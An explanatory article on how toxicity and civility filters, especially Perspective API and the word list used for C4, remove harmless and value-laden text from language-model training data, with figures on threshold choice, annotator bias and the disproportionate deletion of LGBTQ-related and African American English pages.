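# How toxicity and civility filters remove value-laden speech from AI training text

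## What toxicity filtering is and what is in dispute

Toxicity filtering is the deletion of offensive or hateful text from the material used to train a language model. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested sentences from the public web on four filters of the kind that clean training text, and on three programs that screen the input and output of finished models. One sentence that automated systems marked for removal names "a blonde baby dyke and the African-American drag queen" as the most compelling characters in a story, and takes the drag queen for a stand-in for the late activist Sylvia Rivera. "Dyke" is a reclaimed slur, a term of abuse for lesbians that many lesbians also use for themselves without contempt. The people who reviewed the sentence for the study would have kept it. How often such deletions happen, whose writing they affect,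 and whether they matter are all in dispute.

### From the web to a training corpus

A language model learns language mostly by predicting the next word in a very large body of text, called the pretraining corpus. Most of this text comes from the web, usually through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers discard nearly all of the archive's contents.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on an openly documented family of models, describes a pipeline that began with 252.6 billion documents, each roughly the text of one web page. The team dropped pages from sites on a blocklist for spam and adult content, then pages that were too short, too long, repetitive or full of symbols, and then pages that a language detector did not recognise as English, which left 38.8 billion. Deduplication, the removal of exact and near copies, reduced these to 9.7 billion. One classifier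 then sorted the remaining pages into 24 topics, and another, called a quality filter, scored each page for its resemblance to a reference set of explanations and chatbot conversations. The team used these scores to repeat the best pages and drop the worst. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) measured another widely used pipeline, DCLM-Baseline, and found that it keeps 2.1 percent of its original pool.

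*Data Management For Training Large Language Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), gives the usual order as quality filtering, then deduplication, then toxicity filtering. In that order, the toxicity filter acts only on the small part of the web that the earlier steps kept. Not every team follows this order. The Olmo 3 team applies its blocklist at the very start, and the steps its report describes for web text include no toxicity classifier.

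The evidence suggests that quality filtering does not make toxicity filtering unnecessary. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, trained a quality filter on pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. It removed 45 percent of the sentences in their sample but kept 69.3 percent of those that toxicity filters had flagged.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Nearly all toxicity filters compute a score s(x) for a piece of text x and delete the text if s(x) exceeds a threshold t. The developer therefore chooses the score, the threshold and the unit of deletion.

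With a word list, s(x) is 1 if the text contains any banned word and 0 if it does not, whatever the text means. A classifier is a program trained on labelled examples, and its score, usually between 0 and 1, estimates how likely the text is to deserve the label "toxic". Stranisci and Hardmeier set t at 0.8 for two such classifiers, in line with earlier research. A site blocklist scores only the web address, so it removes every page at a blocked address. The unit being filtered matters as much as the score. A slur in a long memoir removes one sentence if the filter works on sentences, but it can remove the whole memoir if the filter works on documents.

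Some thresholds are relative. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a model family from Swiss public research institutions, describes using toxicity classifiers for nine languages and deleting the 5 percent of documents with the highest scores in each language. The threshold t therefore doesn't mark a fixed degree of offensiveness, because the filter removes the same share of documents however toxic the text in a language is overall. Other designs use two thresholds. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for the smaller datasets that developers use after pretraining, accepts text that scores below 0.1, rejects text that scores above 0.5, and can send text in between to a language model for further assessment.

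Any such filter makes two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a harmless text that the filter marks as toxic. The classifier that accompanies Dolma, the corpus behind the first OLMo models, produced one when it flagged a sentence about scraping a little skin off a wart to examine it. A false negative is an abusive text that the filter lets through. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter runs over 1,000 documents, of which 50 are abusive:

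| | Abusive | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter deletes | 40 (true positives) | 60 (false positives) | 100 |
| Filter keeps | 10 (false negatives) | 890 (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of deletions that were correct, here 40 out of 100, or 40 percent. Recall is the share of abusive documents that the filter caught, here 40 out of 50, or 80 percent. Raising t usually improves precision but can never raise recall. The filter keeps about 94 percent of harmless documents, but most of its deletions are still mistakes because abuse is rare in the example. Even a low error rate on harmless text produces more false positives than there are abusive documents.

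Precision and recall don't show whose writing the filter removes by mistake. Suppose that 50 of the 950 harmless documents come from one small community, and that 30 of the 60 false positives are among them. The filter then deletes 60 percent of that community's harmless writing and about 3 percent of everybody else's. Precision and recall would be the same if the errors were spread evenly, so a developer who checks only those two figures would miss the disparity.

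Both measures also depend on knowing which texts are toxic, and readers disagree about that. The two linguistics students who annotated 500 sentences for Stranisci and colleagues agreed on 85 percent of them, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1) of 0.46. They would have kept 88.5 percent of the sentences the filters flagged. That would put the filters' precision under 12 percent, but the sample deliberately over-represents sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the figure does not apply to the web at large.

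### Who filters, and what they disclose

Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on English language models and sorted the developers' ways of choosing and filtering text into eight strategies. Some developers select good text by relying on authoritative sources (BERT learned from Wikipedia and a collection of books), starting from pages that users have endorsed, or applying a quality filter (GPT-3). Others remove offensive content directly, with word lists and similar rules (the C4 corpus, for Google's T5 model), toxicity classifiers (Dolma) or blocklists of web addresses (Falcon). A few ask people to help choose text. The organisers of the BLOOM project, for example, held hackathons at which language communities listed sites to include. In the last strategy, which Stranisci and Hardmeier call a safety policy, the developer assesses harmful text against its own rules. Google's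 report on Gemini, for example, mentions filtering according to company policies.

For ten of the models in the survey, among them GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, the reports mention no filtering strategy, which does not prove that no filtering took place. The survey finds that openness rose and then fell. The earliest reports did not discuss harmful text. After a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues on the dangers of large language models, several teams published both their filters and the results. More recent reports tend to be generic. The one on Google's Gemma models, for example, briefly mentions heuristics and classifiers "to remove harmful or low-quality content". Stranisci and Hardmeier connect the decline in openness to a shift of interest towards measures taken after pretraining.

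The open projects of 2025 and 2026 are the exception, but their approaches differ. The described steps for Olmo 3 include no toxicity classifier, while Apertus filters out a fixed 5 percent. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which covers a Portuguese corpus, removes documents with a toxicity score above 3 from the main training set at the end of the pipeline and keeps them as a separate subset for research. It also attaches scores to every document so that other developers can set a different threshold.

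This openness lets outsiders trace a filter back to its labels. The Apertus team trained its classifiers largely on a dataset from *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024). A language model labelled the dataset by grading old books and newspapers from 0 to 3 on violence and four kinds of bias. A grade of 1 covers text that only implies a bias or hints at violence, and the Apertus team counted any total above 0 as toxic. Arnett and colleagues had found that the models they tested were very sensitive to any description of violent events, so a sober account of a massacre could have been labelled toxic in the classifiers' training data.

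Few models permit this sort of check. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) provides an auditable list of all the model's training datasets and describes fully open models as increasingly rare. Researchers can therefore mostly measure only open corpora and public filters, and outsiders can only infer how the training data for the largest commercial models was filtered.

### Why developers filter

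A model imitates its training text, and the raw web contains a good deal of abuse. Removing the abuse makes the model less likely to produce it. Wang and colleagues give this as the purpose of toxicity filtering and consider the method effective, though somewhat harmful to the model's other abilities. The people whom abuse targets stand to gain the most from filtering. Arnett and colleagues work with public-domain texts, mostly from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when norms of language about minorities were very different. They present careful curation as a way to avoid harming the most vulnerable groups.

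Arnett and colleagues want developers who publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up a model) to start safety work with the training data instead of waiting until the model is trained. Anyone can run such a model without the developer's moderation tools. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, argue more generally that adversaries can easily bypass fixes made after training, whereas filtering the data beforehand is robust and inexpensive. They tested this by removing medical knowledge. Filtering offensive speech may work differently, because such speech turns up in every subject and whether it is offensive depends heavily on context.

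Cost and compliance are further motives. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) argues that a cleaner corpus reduces the cost of aligning the model later, although its method rewrites toxic text instead of removing it. The Apertus team classes toxicity filtering as compliance, along with respecting websites' opt-outs from crawling and masking personal data.

These reasons also explain why a developer might set a low threshold for removing pages and tolerate many false positives. Web text is abundant, so a lost page is easy to replace, while one hateful answer can harm a user and damage the developer's reputation. This reasoning holds as long as the replacement pages resemble the lost ones. More text from elsewhere does not make up for losses that fall heavily on particular speakers or subjects.

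### The two claims

Value-laden speech is text that expresses or argues for a judgement of what is good, wrong, owed or unjust, such as a sermon, a strike leaflet or a furious review of a landlord. Civility means following the norms of polite and respectful discussion. Intolerance means denying people equal standing or rights because of who they are. Civility depends on the manner of a text and intolerance on the position it takes, so a courteous essay can argue that a religious minority should lose the vote, and a tenant can swear at the landlord in every line without denying anybody's rights.

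Toxicity labels differ in which of these they capture. Wang and colleagues repeat a common definition of toxicity as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion", which mainly describes incivility. The labels used by Arnett and colleagues came closer to capturing intolerance. Their annotators graded bias against groups, along with violence, and disregarded slurs and offensive terms so that the classifier would not flag text for its vocabulary alone.

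Critics of filtering claim that filters remove moral protest and minority perspectives at a higher rate than comparable text from other people. To test this, researchers have to compare how much harmless text by or about one group a filter deletes with how much it deletes for everyone else. The 2026 audit makes such a comparison and finds that some systems, though not all, flag mentions of transgender people and women more often than mentions of others. But a sentence can mention transgender people without having a transgender author or expressing protest, so the evidence on identity terms (words that name social groups) is more direct than the evidence on protest.

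The critics' normative claim that such removal is a loss does not follow from the figures. Someone could accept every number and reply that the same convictions appear in politer form elsewhere in the corpus, where a model can learn them. This reply has some force when the angry text and the polite text make the same judgement, but less when the anger is part of the judgement. A measured report of an eviction may leave out how gravely the evicted family took it, and a model that learns only from measured reports gets a skewed sample of what people condemn and how strongly. The critics' claim also does not depend on filters affecting some groups more than others, since a filter that removed protest evenly from every group would still remove it. It does depend largely on whether people who protest against an injustice owe civility to those who hear them, and philosophers disagree about that.

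## How a norm of polite discussion became the label "toxic"

The most widely used toxicity label is largely a label for incivility, because it grew out of rules for keeping online discussions polite. Perspective API, a free service that scores text for toxicity, defines it as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion, and Wang and colleagues repeat this definition. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched the service in 2017 to help websites moderate their comment sections.

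Jigsaw wanted to let more people speak. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the project to a meeting with women targeted by Gamergate, a harassment campaign in the video-game world. The team concluded that abuse makes people give up on conversations, and cited a survey in which 27 percent of American internet users said they had decided not to post something after seeing someone harassed. The team therefore defined toxicity by damage to a conversation, so a comment that denies a group's rights is toxic only insofar as it also discourages readers from taking part.

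### The rules of Wikipedia and the New York Times

Each Wikipedia article has a talk page, where volunteers argue about the text. The site forbids personal attacks there, and its administrators can remove an attack and block the person who wrote it. *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) used talk-page comments to build training data for a classifier that detects personal attacks. Wulczyn worked for the foundation that runs Wikipedia, and the other two worked for Jigsaw. They first drew 37,611 comments at random, but fewer than 1 percent were attacks, too few to train a classifier well, so they added 78,126 comments that users blocked for personal attacks had written around the time of their blocks. About 17 percent of these were attacks. Wikipedia's administrators thus influenced the data both by setting the rule and by choosing whom to block.

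Crowd workers then answered whether each comment contained a personal attack or harassment. They could tick a box for an attack that the comment merely reported or quoted, but the researchers didn't use that answer. Their label therefore doesn't separate insulting someone from complaining about the insult. The researchers had tried several wordings of the question and kept the one on which annotators agreed most, but agreement was still only 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

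"Toxic" covers much more than personal attacks. For a later dataset, Jigsaw had about 5,000 crowd workers rate some 160,000 talk-page comments for toxicity. *Conversations Gone Awry* (2018), a study of how Wikipedia discussions turn hostile, used a classifier to find toxic comments. The classifier flagged personal attacks, but also "Wikipedia SUCKS!", needless swearing, and a request to read the earlier discussion before "bringing up this stupid suggestion again". The last comment is rude about a suggestion, so editors could reasonably disagree about whether it breaks a rule against attacking people.

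According to Rieder and Skop, Jigsaw's second source of data was the New York Times, which shared 16 million moderated comments going back to 2007, with the moderators' reasons for rejecting some of them. Jigsaw used these to train a separate set of scores, including "inflammatory", "unsubstantial" and "likely to reject", so the newspaper's standards did not produce the main toxicity score. But other news sites adopted the rejection score, and with it the newspaper's standards. Bassey Etim, a former community editor at the newspaper, told Rieder and Skop that most rejected comments were tagged "inflammatory", and that his team would have used finer tags had it known what they would be for.

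A newspaper can reasonably keep its comment section as polite as it likes, since a rejected commenter can publish elsewhere. But a corpus filter applies the same standard to the rest of the web too.

### From a comment to a score

To build its main toxicity score, Jigsaw started with a private collection of messages that included Wikipedia comments. At least ten crowd workers, who had passed a test on examples with known answers, rated each message on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". They saw each message without the conversation around it. Jigsaw combined their ratings into one label per message and trained a neural network to predict the label from the words.

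The network's score for a new text estimates how likely a reader is to find it toxic. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* gives the example of a comment that 7 out of 10 people call toxic, for which a model might predict 70 percent. A high score therefore means that many readers would probably object, not that the offence is serious. A mild insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a veiled threat that half of readers miss.

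The workers applied a slightly different definition from the one Jigsaw gave the public. Their instructions, which Rieder and Skop quote, described a toxic message as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, "or otherwise somewhat likely" to drive a user out of the discussion or stop them sharing their views. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, point out that this changes the logic. Under the public definition, a comment must be both rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave, while the instructions require only one of these two conditions. The instructions therefore cover every comment that meets the public definition, as well as comments that meet only one condition.

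Suppose a tenant swears about a rent rise on a tenants' forum, and the other members cheer. The comment is toxic under the instructions because it is rude, but not under the public definition, because it drives nobody away. A polite comment could also be toxic under the instructions if its subject would be painful enough to make some readers leave. A worker who finds a comment rude never has to consider whether anyone would leave, even if "or otherwise" is read to mean that rudeness is one way of driving people away.

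Hartmann and colleagues also doubt that toxic comments reliably make people leave. In one field experiment they cite, removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds made them spend less time on the site. Another study found that toxic conversations on Twitter grew larger and deeper than others. The same comment may repel some readers and attract others, depending on which side they are on.

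In an early failure on political speech, Perspective rated the sentence "people will die if they kill Obamacare" as highly toxic, the journalist Violet Blue reported in 2017. The example now appears in H2O, a collection of open law textbooks. The sentence makes a prediction about a health law and accuses those who want to repeal it, but it contains no insult. Jigsaw has since retrained the model, so the current version may score the sentence differently.

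### How annotators' beliefs change the label

The label records what readers object to, so it depends on who the readers are. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism, then measured the participants' own attitudes. The posts included racist statements without swearing, such as a stated preference against black doctors, and swearing without prejudice, such as a complaint about mosquito bites.

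The more strongly participants endorsed racist beliefs, the less racist they found the anti-Black posts (a correlation of −0.57, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation and 0 is none). People who valued tradition and obedience also found these posts less racist (−0.24), but they found the harmless swearing more offensive (0.25). A panel of such people would therefore tend to label bad manners more reliably than intolerance. These are correlations among volunteers, and the two concerning tradition are modest.

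*How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* (2023), a smaller experiment with similar results, reports that the political leaning and sexist attitudes of 109 annotators affected how accurately they labelled sexist and misogynistic hate speech and how readily they applied the labels.

Sap and colleagues then used 571 further posts to check whose ratings Perspective's scores resembled. On the anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of participants who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of participants who scored low. The difference fell just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.056), and the researchers call the comparison a pilot study. The result is a reason to investigate Jigsaw's annotators, but Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw never documented who they were, so outsiders cannot tell whether a given bias came from the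 annotators, their instructions or the choice of text.

Clearer instructions might reduce the influence of annotators' personal beliefs. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) recommends that dataset makers decide in advance whether to include annotators' own views or keep them out. Jigsaw's instructions mixed the two approaches. They gave a definition and eight examples, but workers still had to decide what counts as "unreasonable".

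Combining the ratings into one label also hides how divided the annotators were. Wulczyn and colleagues had partly fixed this on the Wikipedia data by training a classifier on the share of annotators who saw an attack, instead of on the majority verdict. This classifier was better even at predicting the majority verdict. But every annotator still counts equally in the share, so a small group that understands a phrase differently from everyone else has little effect on it.

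### Missing context, arbitrary thresholds and silent changes

Perspective receives only the text, with no information about the author, the addressee or the conversation. Wulczyn and colleagues had designed their Wikipedia classifier this way so that anybody could test it by typing in examples and it would work outside Wikipedia. A tool that needed information about the speaker would have been little use for filtering anonymous web pages.

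The drawback is that identical words get the same score regardless of who says them or why. Jigsaw's *Research* page summarises an experiment in which context made some posts seem more toxic and others less. A significant share of labels could flip if annotators did not see that context. Surprisingly, giving it to classifiers did not make them more accurate. Hartmann and colleagues also mention that the service scored only the first 501 characters of each input, a limit that Jigsaw's documentation omits. A developer who submitted a whole web page would have received a score for roughly its first paragraph.

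Jigsaw's toxicity score is easy to misread as the probability that a text is abusive. Jigsaw normalised its scores on a dataset that was half toxic, while fewer than 1 in 100 comments in the random sample from Wikipedia were attacks. Suppose that a score of 0.9 meant a 90 percent chance of toxicity in the balanced dataset, or odds of 9 to 1. In a collection where 1 text in 100 is toxic, the prior odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1. If toxic and harmless texts otherwise score as before, the odds for a text with a score of 0.9 become 9 to 99, a probability of about 8 percent. The right threshold therefore depends on how common abuse is in the collection. Jigsaw gave advice on thresholds, but researchers had tested them only for particular collections and tasks. Hartmann and colleagues found that people chose cut-offs such as 0.5 or 0.7 study by study and often did not report them.

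A fixed threshold didn't guarantee a fixed standard either, because Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every update. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, using RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 web sentences that researchers use to test language models. Its creators had scored the sentences by September 2020 and chosen 25,000 from each quarter of the scale. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored them in February 2023, only about 5,000 were left in the top quarter.

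The dataset also splits each sentence into an opening, called a prompt, and a continuation. Pozzobon and colleagues report a net fall of 49 percent in prompts labelled toxic, but their published counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give a fall of 46 percent. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way.

Some of this change may well have been improvement, since slurs evolve and Jigsaw was trying to correct known biases. But because of it, a developer who filtered pages in 2020 could have deleted a very different amount of text from one who filtered the same pages at the same threshold in 2023. Unless the developers recorded the date and kept the scores, nobody can now reconstruct what they removed.

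### How well the score measures incivility

Even as a measure of bad manners, the "toxic" label performs poorly on political text. Hartmann and colleagues report a test by Gervais, Dye and Chin (2025), who compared Perspective's scores for tweets by members of the US Congress with human judgements of political incivility. The best F1 score at any threshold was 0.33. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), so it is high only if both are high. At that score, a filter that caught 80 percent of the uncivil tweets would have a precision of about 21 percent, so roughly four out of five tweets it flagged would be civil.

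*From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (Hede, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) compared Perspective's scores with human ratings of February 2019 transcripts from PBS NewsHour, The Rachel Maddow Show on MSNBC, and Hannity on Fox News. Two people rated each of 219 passages on scales such as rude to polite and hostile to friendly. Their ratings correlated with Perspective's scores at 0.51. When the researchers compared whole transcripts by their number of uncivil turns, the correlation fell to 0.29. The human raters found Fox the least civil and PBS the most civil, but Perspective ranked PBS as less civil than MSNBC.

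Sarcasm explains much of the difference. Human raters gave one MSNBC passage, which mocked the White House for taking its cue from a breakfast show, 7.5 out of 10 for incivility, while Perspective gave it 0.12 out of 1. The tool did better with Fox, where incivility was more often name-calling, as it is in comment sections. Only one of the passages that people found civil or borderline scored above 0.5, so the tool produced few false positives on the passages at that threshold. In the full transcripts, though, many of the PBS and Fox turns it flagged were civil.

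Both tests used Perspective outside the comment sections Jigsaw built it for, and a web corpus is even less like a comment section than the text in those tests. Perspective's errors in these tests also have a social pattern. A writer who can express contempt through irony is more likely to avoid a high toxicity score than one who swears or calls names, even if readers find both equally uncivil.

Some researchers have responded by measuring manner and intolerance separately. In *Quantifying the Spread of Online Incivility in Brazilian Politics*, Zhang, Amsler and colleagues (2025) classified about 5 million tweets from Brazil's 2022 election using four categories: impoliteness, violent rhetoric, hate speech and stereotyping, and threats to democratic institutions. Perspective also offered separate scores, including one for profanity and one for "identity attack", which is closer to intolerance.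 A developer could have filtered on identity attack without filtering on profanity, but according to Hartmann and colleagues, later work generally kept only the overall toxicity score.

### One tool for filtering and grading

Perspective was free and fast, and it arrived just as researchers began to need such a tool. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. In 50 of them, researchers used it to measure online discussion; in 29, to filter training text for language models, as teams at Google and DeepMind did; and in 61, to evaluate what models or their users write.

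In a typical evaluation, a researcher gives a model the opening of a sentence from RealToxicityPrompts and uses Perspective to score 25 of the model's continuations. One common measure is how often at least one of the 25 continuations scores above 0.5. HELM, a widely cited comparison of language models, used a smaller version with five continuations for each of 1,000 prompts. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored HELM's results, one OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd out of 37, although its text had not changed.

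The evaluation becomes circular when developers have also used the same score to filter the training corpus. Suppose Perspective wrongly rates furious accounts of evictions as toxic. The filter deletes them, and a model trained on the remaining text becomes less likely to write that way. Perspective then gives the model a better score in the evaluation, partly for avoiding harmless language. A second model trained on the accounts would get a worse score for writing like them, so a developer who looked only at the scores would conclude that the filter had worked.

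Researchers also used Perspective's scores as labels to train new classifiers. They then judged those classifiers by how well they agreed with Perspective, so one that corrected a mistake of Perspective's would have scored lower for it.

It is uncertain how much harm this did. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge in their position paper that their evidence for a self-reinforcing loop is qualitative. Their argument holds even if the effect is small, because a test that shares a filter's errors cannot detect them. Detecting them requires an independent standard, such as human ratings.

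### The case for Perspective

Much of what critics know about Perspective comes from what Jigsaw itself published. Jigsaw's researchers reported that early versions scored harmless sentences naming an identity, such as "I am a gay man", as toxic, and the company then ran a public competition to reduce the problem. It also released large datasets and worked with academics. Hartmann and colleagues call this openness rare among commercial providers, and warn that the amount of criticism Perspective receives does not show that it is worse than tools nobody can inspect.

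Perspective was often better than the alternatives. In a 2025 comparison by Tonneau and colleagues, which Hartmann and colleagues cite, it detected hate speech very poorly under real-world conditions but still outperformed the academic models. A developer who wanted to remove abuse in, say, 2021 could therefore have chosen Perspective for good reasons and still deleted a lot of harmless text.

Jigsaw can also reply that it advised against some of these uses. Rieder and Skop report that it discouraged fully automated moderation because machine learning models "will always make some mistakes". It intended the scores to help human moderators decide which comments to look at first, and a moderator can correct a mistake. Corpus filtering deletes text without this review. The reply is a weaker defence of Google as a whole, because Google's own teams were among those that used the tool to filter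 training text.

### What the successors inherit

Perspective will close on 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind, and says it will not directly help users move to another service. After the closure, researchers won't be able to rescore old results or test the model for new biases. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, which preserves a record of the model's past behaviour but not the model itself. They have also asked Jigsaw to release the models and the annotation guidelines.

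The "toxic" label will outlast Jigsaw's service, since Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data from three Jigsaw competitions. According to its documentation, Detoxify is likely to score profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". OpenAI's moderation service has its own list of thirteen categories but, like Jigsaw's, is free and can change without users noticing. Newer classifiers such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma depart further from Jigsaw's definition, because users write their own description of what to flag. A developer could set them to flag intolerance and ignore swearing, or could use Jigsaw's definition.

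Systems that outperform Perspective may still get their standard of toxicity from it. Stanford researchers Hanley and Durumeric trained an open toxicity detector that beats Perspective on the test portion of Civil Comments. Jigsaw released this dataset of comments from a platform that closed in 2017, with toxicity labels from crowd workers. A better score means the detector agrees more closely with those workers about what is toxic.

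## Word lists that delete whole documents

The word list is the simplest toxicity filter, because it needs neither annotators nor a trained classifier. The best-known dataset filtered this way is C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Google researchers made from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot to train their T5 model. They dropped every page that contained a word from a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". They also dropped lines that did not end in a punctuation mark, pages with fewer than five sentences, and pages that a language detector was less than 99 percent sure were in English.

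### A list made for search suggestions

The list comes from Shutterstock, a company that sells stock images. In the accompanying note, *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012), the company says it uses the list to filter what its autocomplete and recommendation systems offer. It chose entries by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" The company calls the choice subjective, provides lists for more than 25 languages, including Klingon, and invites anyone to add words.

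This is a sensible test for a search box. Someone who types "v" into a photo library does not need "vagina" as a suggestion, and anyone who wants such pictures can still type the whole word. But a developer who applies the same list to a training corpus removes every page that contains a listed word.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, put the list at about 400 entries, overwhelmingly related to sex, with a handful of racial slurs and terms connected with white supremacy. They single out "twink", gay slang for a slim young man, and argue that banning such words weakens the influence of websites that LGBTQ people have built for themselves. *swearWords.json*, a file of 341 entries that appears to be an older copy of the list, gives an idea of the rest. Many entries name sexual acts or kinds of pornography, but others have everyday uses:

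- Sexual health: "vagina", "vulva", "penis", "rectum", "semen" and "intercourse". A clinic's page on contraception could hardly avoid all of them.
- Queer life: "gay sex", "homoerotic", "bi curious" and "twink", along with several slurs that some of the people they target have reclaimed.
- Abuse: "rape", "rapist", "date rape", "incest" and "pedophile", which survivors, courts and helplines all need.
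- Racism and its history: "swastika", "neonazi", "white power" and "negro", the last of which was the ordinary word for Black Americans in the civil-rights speeches of the early 1960s.

The list has no entry for "sexual assault", "abuse" or "raped". If the filter matches whole words, it keeps a page where a survivor writes "he raped me" but removes one where a survivor writes "it was rape", although both make the same accusation. C4's filter also ignores the difference between using a word and discussing it, so it excludes direct critiques of the listed words, as an essay in Startwords, a digital-humanities periodical from Princeton, points out.

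C4's creators may have used a different version of the list, so we can't be certain that they used any particular entry in the file. Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset* reports that the Washington Post found "swastika" more than 72,000 times in C4, although the word is in the file. Google may have applied a version without that word, or the newspaper may have searched a copy of C4 that was not filtered with the list.

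### Why long texts are most at risk

Suppose that each word of a harmless text has a probability p of being on the list, independently of the others. A text of n words survives only if none of them is listed, so the probability that the filter deletes it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If a listed word turns up innocently once in 10,000 words, the filter deletes a 300-word page about 3 percent of the time and a 3,000-word essay about 26 percent of the time. A short book of 30,000 words on a single web page has almost no chance:

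| Innocent use of a listed word | 300 words | 3,000 words | 30,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100,000 words | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |
| Once in 10,000 words | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| Once in 1,000 words | 26% | 95% | nearly 100% |

Making a document ten times as long raises its risk of deletion about as much as using listed words ten times as often. If a nurse uses a listed anatomical word once in every 1,000 words and a film critic uses a listed word once in every 10,000, the nurse's short post is about as likely to be deleted as an essay by the critic that is ten times as long.

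In real text, listed words tend to cluster. Someone who writes "vagina" once is likely to write it again in the next paragraph. If listed words always came in groups of ten, an average rate of once in 10,000 words would mean that only about 3 percent of 3,000-word essays contained one, instead of 26 percent. But the groups would fall in texts about contraception, sexuality or sexual violence, and the filter would delete nearly all of those texts.

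C4's own figures fit the prediction about length. Google had published the scripts for making the corpus but not the corpus itself, and running the scripts costs thousands of dollars. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, filled the gap with three downloadable versions: one with no filter except for language, one with every filter except the word list, and one with every filter. The difference between the last two is exactly what the word list removed:

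| | Pages | Tokens (roughly, words) |
|---|---|---|
| Every filter except the word list | 395 million | 198 billion |
| Every filter | 365 million | 156 billion |
| Removed by the word list | 30 million (7.6%) | 42 billion (21%) |

The deleted pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the surviving ones about 430. Some of this difference may have another cause, for example if pornographic pages tend to be long. A developer who counted only pages would still have underestimated the loss of text by almost two thirds.

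### What the list removed from C4

To find out what the deleted pages were about, Dodge and colleagues used a program to sort a random sample of 100,000 into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, containing 31 percent of the pages, were largely sexual. Other clusters dealt with medicine, science, religion, law, politics, gaming and infant care.

Some of the 69 percent may have been correct deletions, because some of the other clusters corresponded to hate speech, which the filter was meant to catch. Clusters also reflect only the typical vocabulary of their pages, so a mostly sexual cluster can include an advice column and a medical one can include an obscene joke. Still, the list was a poor detector of pornography, since most of what it removed was about something else.

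Dodge and colleagues then searched for 22 patterns of identity terms, covering gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and measured how strongly each went together with deletion. Their measure was pointwise mutual information, or PMI. For a term m and the event of deletion d,

PMI(m, d) = log [ P(m and d) / (P(m) × P(d)) ].

The value is zero if pages with the term are deleted as often as pages in general, and log 2 if they are deleted twice as often. Terms for sexual orientation had the highest values: "lesbian", "gay", "homosexual", "bisexual" and "heterosexual". The inclusion of "heterosexual" suggests that the list removes writing about sexuality in general, not only about minorities. But lesbian, gay and bisexual people have to name their orientation more often than heterosexual people do, so even a filter that treated all these words alike would remove more writing about them.

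Pornography could also explain these deletions, because pornographic sites use "lesbian" as a category. The researchers therefore read a random sample of 50 deleted documents and classed 22 percent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" as non-offensive or non-sexual. With so few documents, either figure could be off by more than ten percentage points. On this evidence, most of the deleted documents were the kind the filter was meant to remove, but a substantial minority were not. Several of the harmless pages were about same-sex relationships, and the researchers report that the filter excluded legislative debates about same-sex marriage. Those debates are value-laden speech, since the participants argue about which rights the law should give couples.

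The most quoted result concerns dialect. Dodge and colleagues could not know who had written the pages, so they used a statistical model that estimates the variety of English in a text. Its creators had trained it on 60 million tweets with known locations, using census figures on race and ethnicity for those places. Each page received the variety that the model considered most probable:

| Inferred variety of English | Share of pages that the list deleted |
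|---|---|
| African American Language (AAL) | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

The list thus deleted pages in AAL, the rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans use, almost seven times as often as white-aligned pages. Because these rates cover harmful and harmless pages together, they do not show how much of the difference came from false positives.

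The model may also inflate the gap. It was trained on tweets but applied to web pages, and it may classify text as AAL partly because of words that are on the list. One such word may be a respelled form of the N-word, which Dodge and colleagues give as an example of a listed word and which many Black speakers use among themselves without contempt. If so, a page containing it would be more likely to count as AAL and certain to be deleted. Deleting those pages is a real loss, because the word is part of how some people write. But AAL pages without the word might be deleted at a rate well below 42 percent. Later studies of toxicity classifiers tested for dialect bias more directly.

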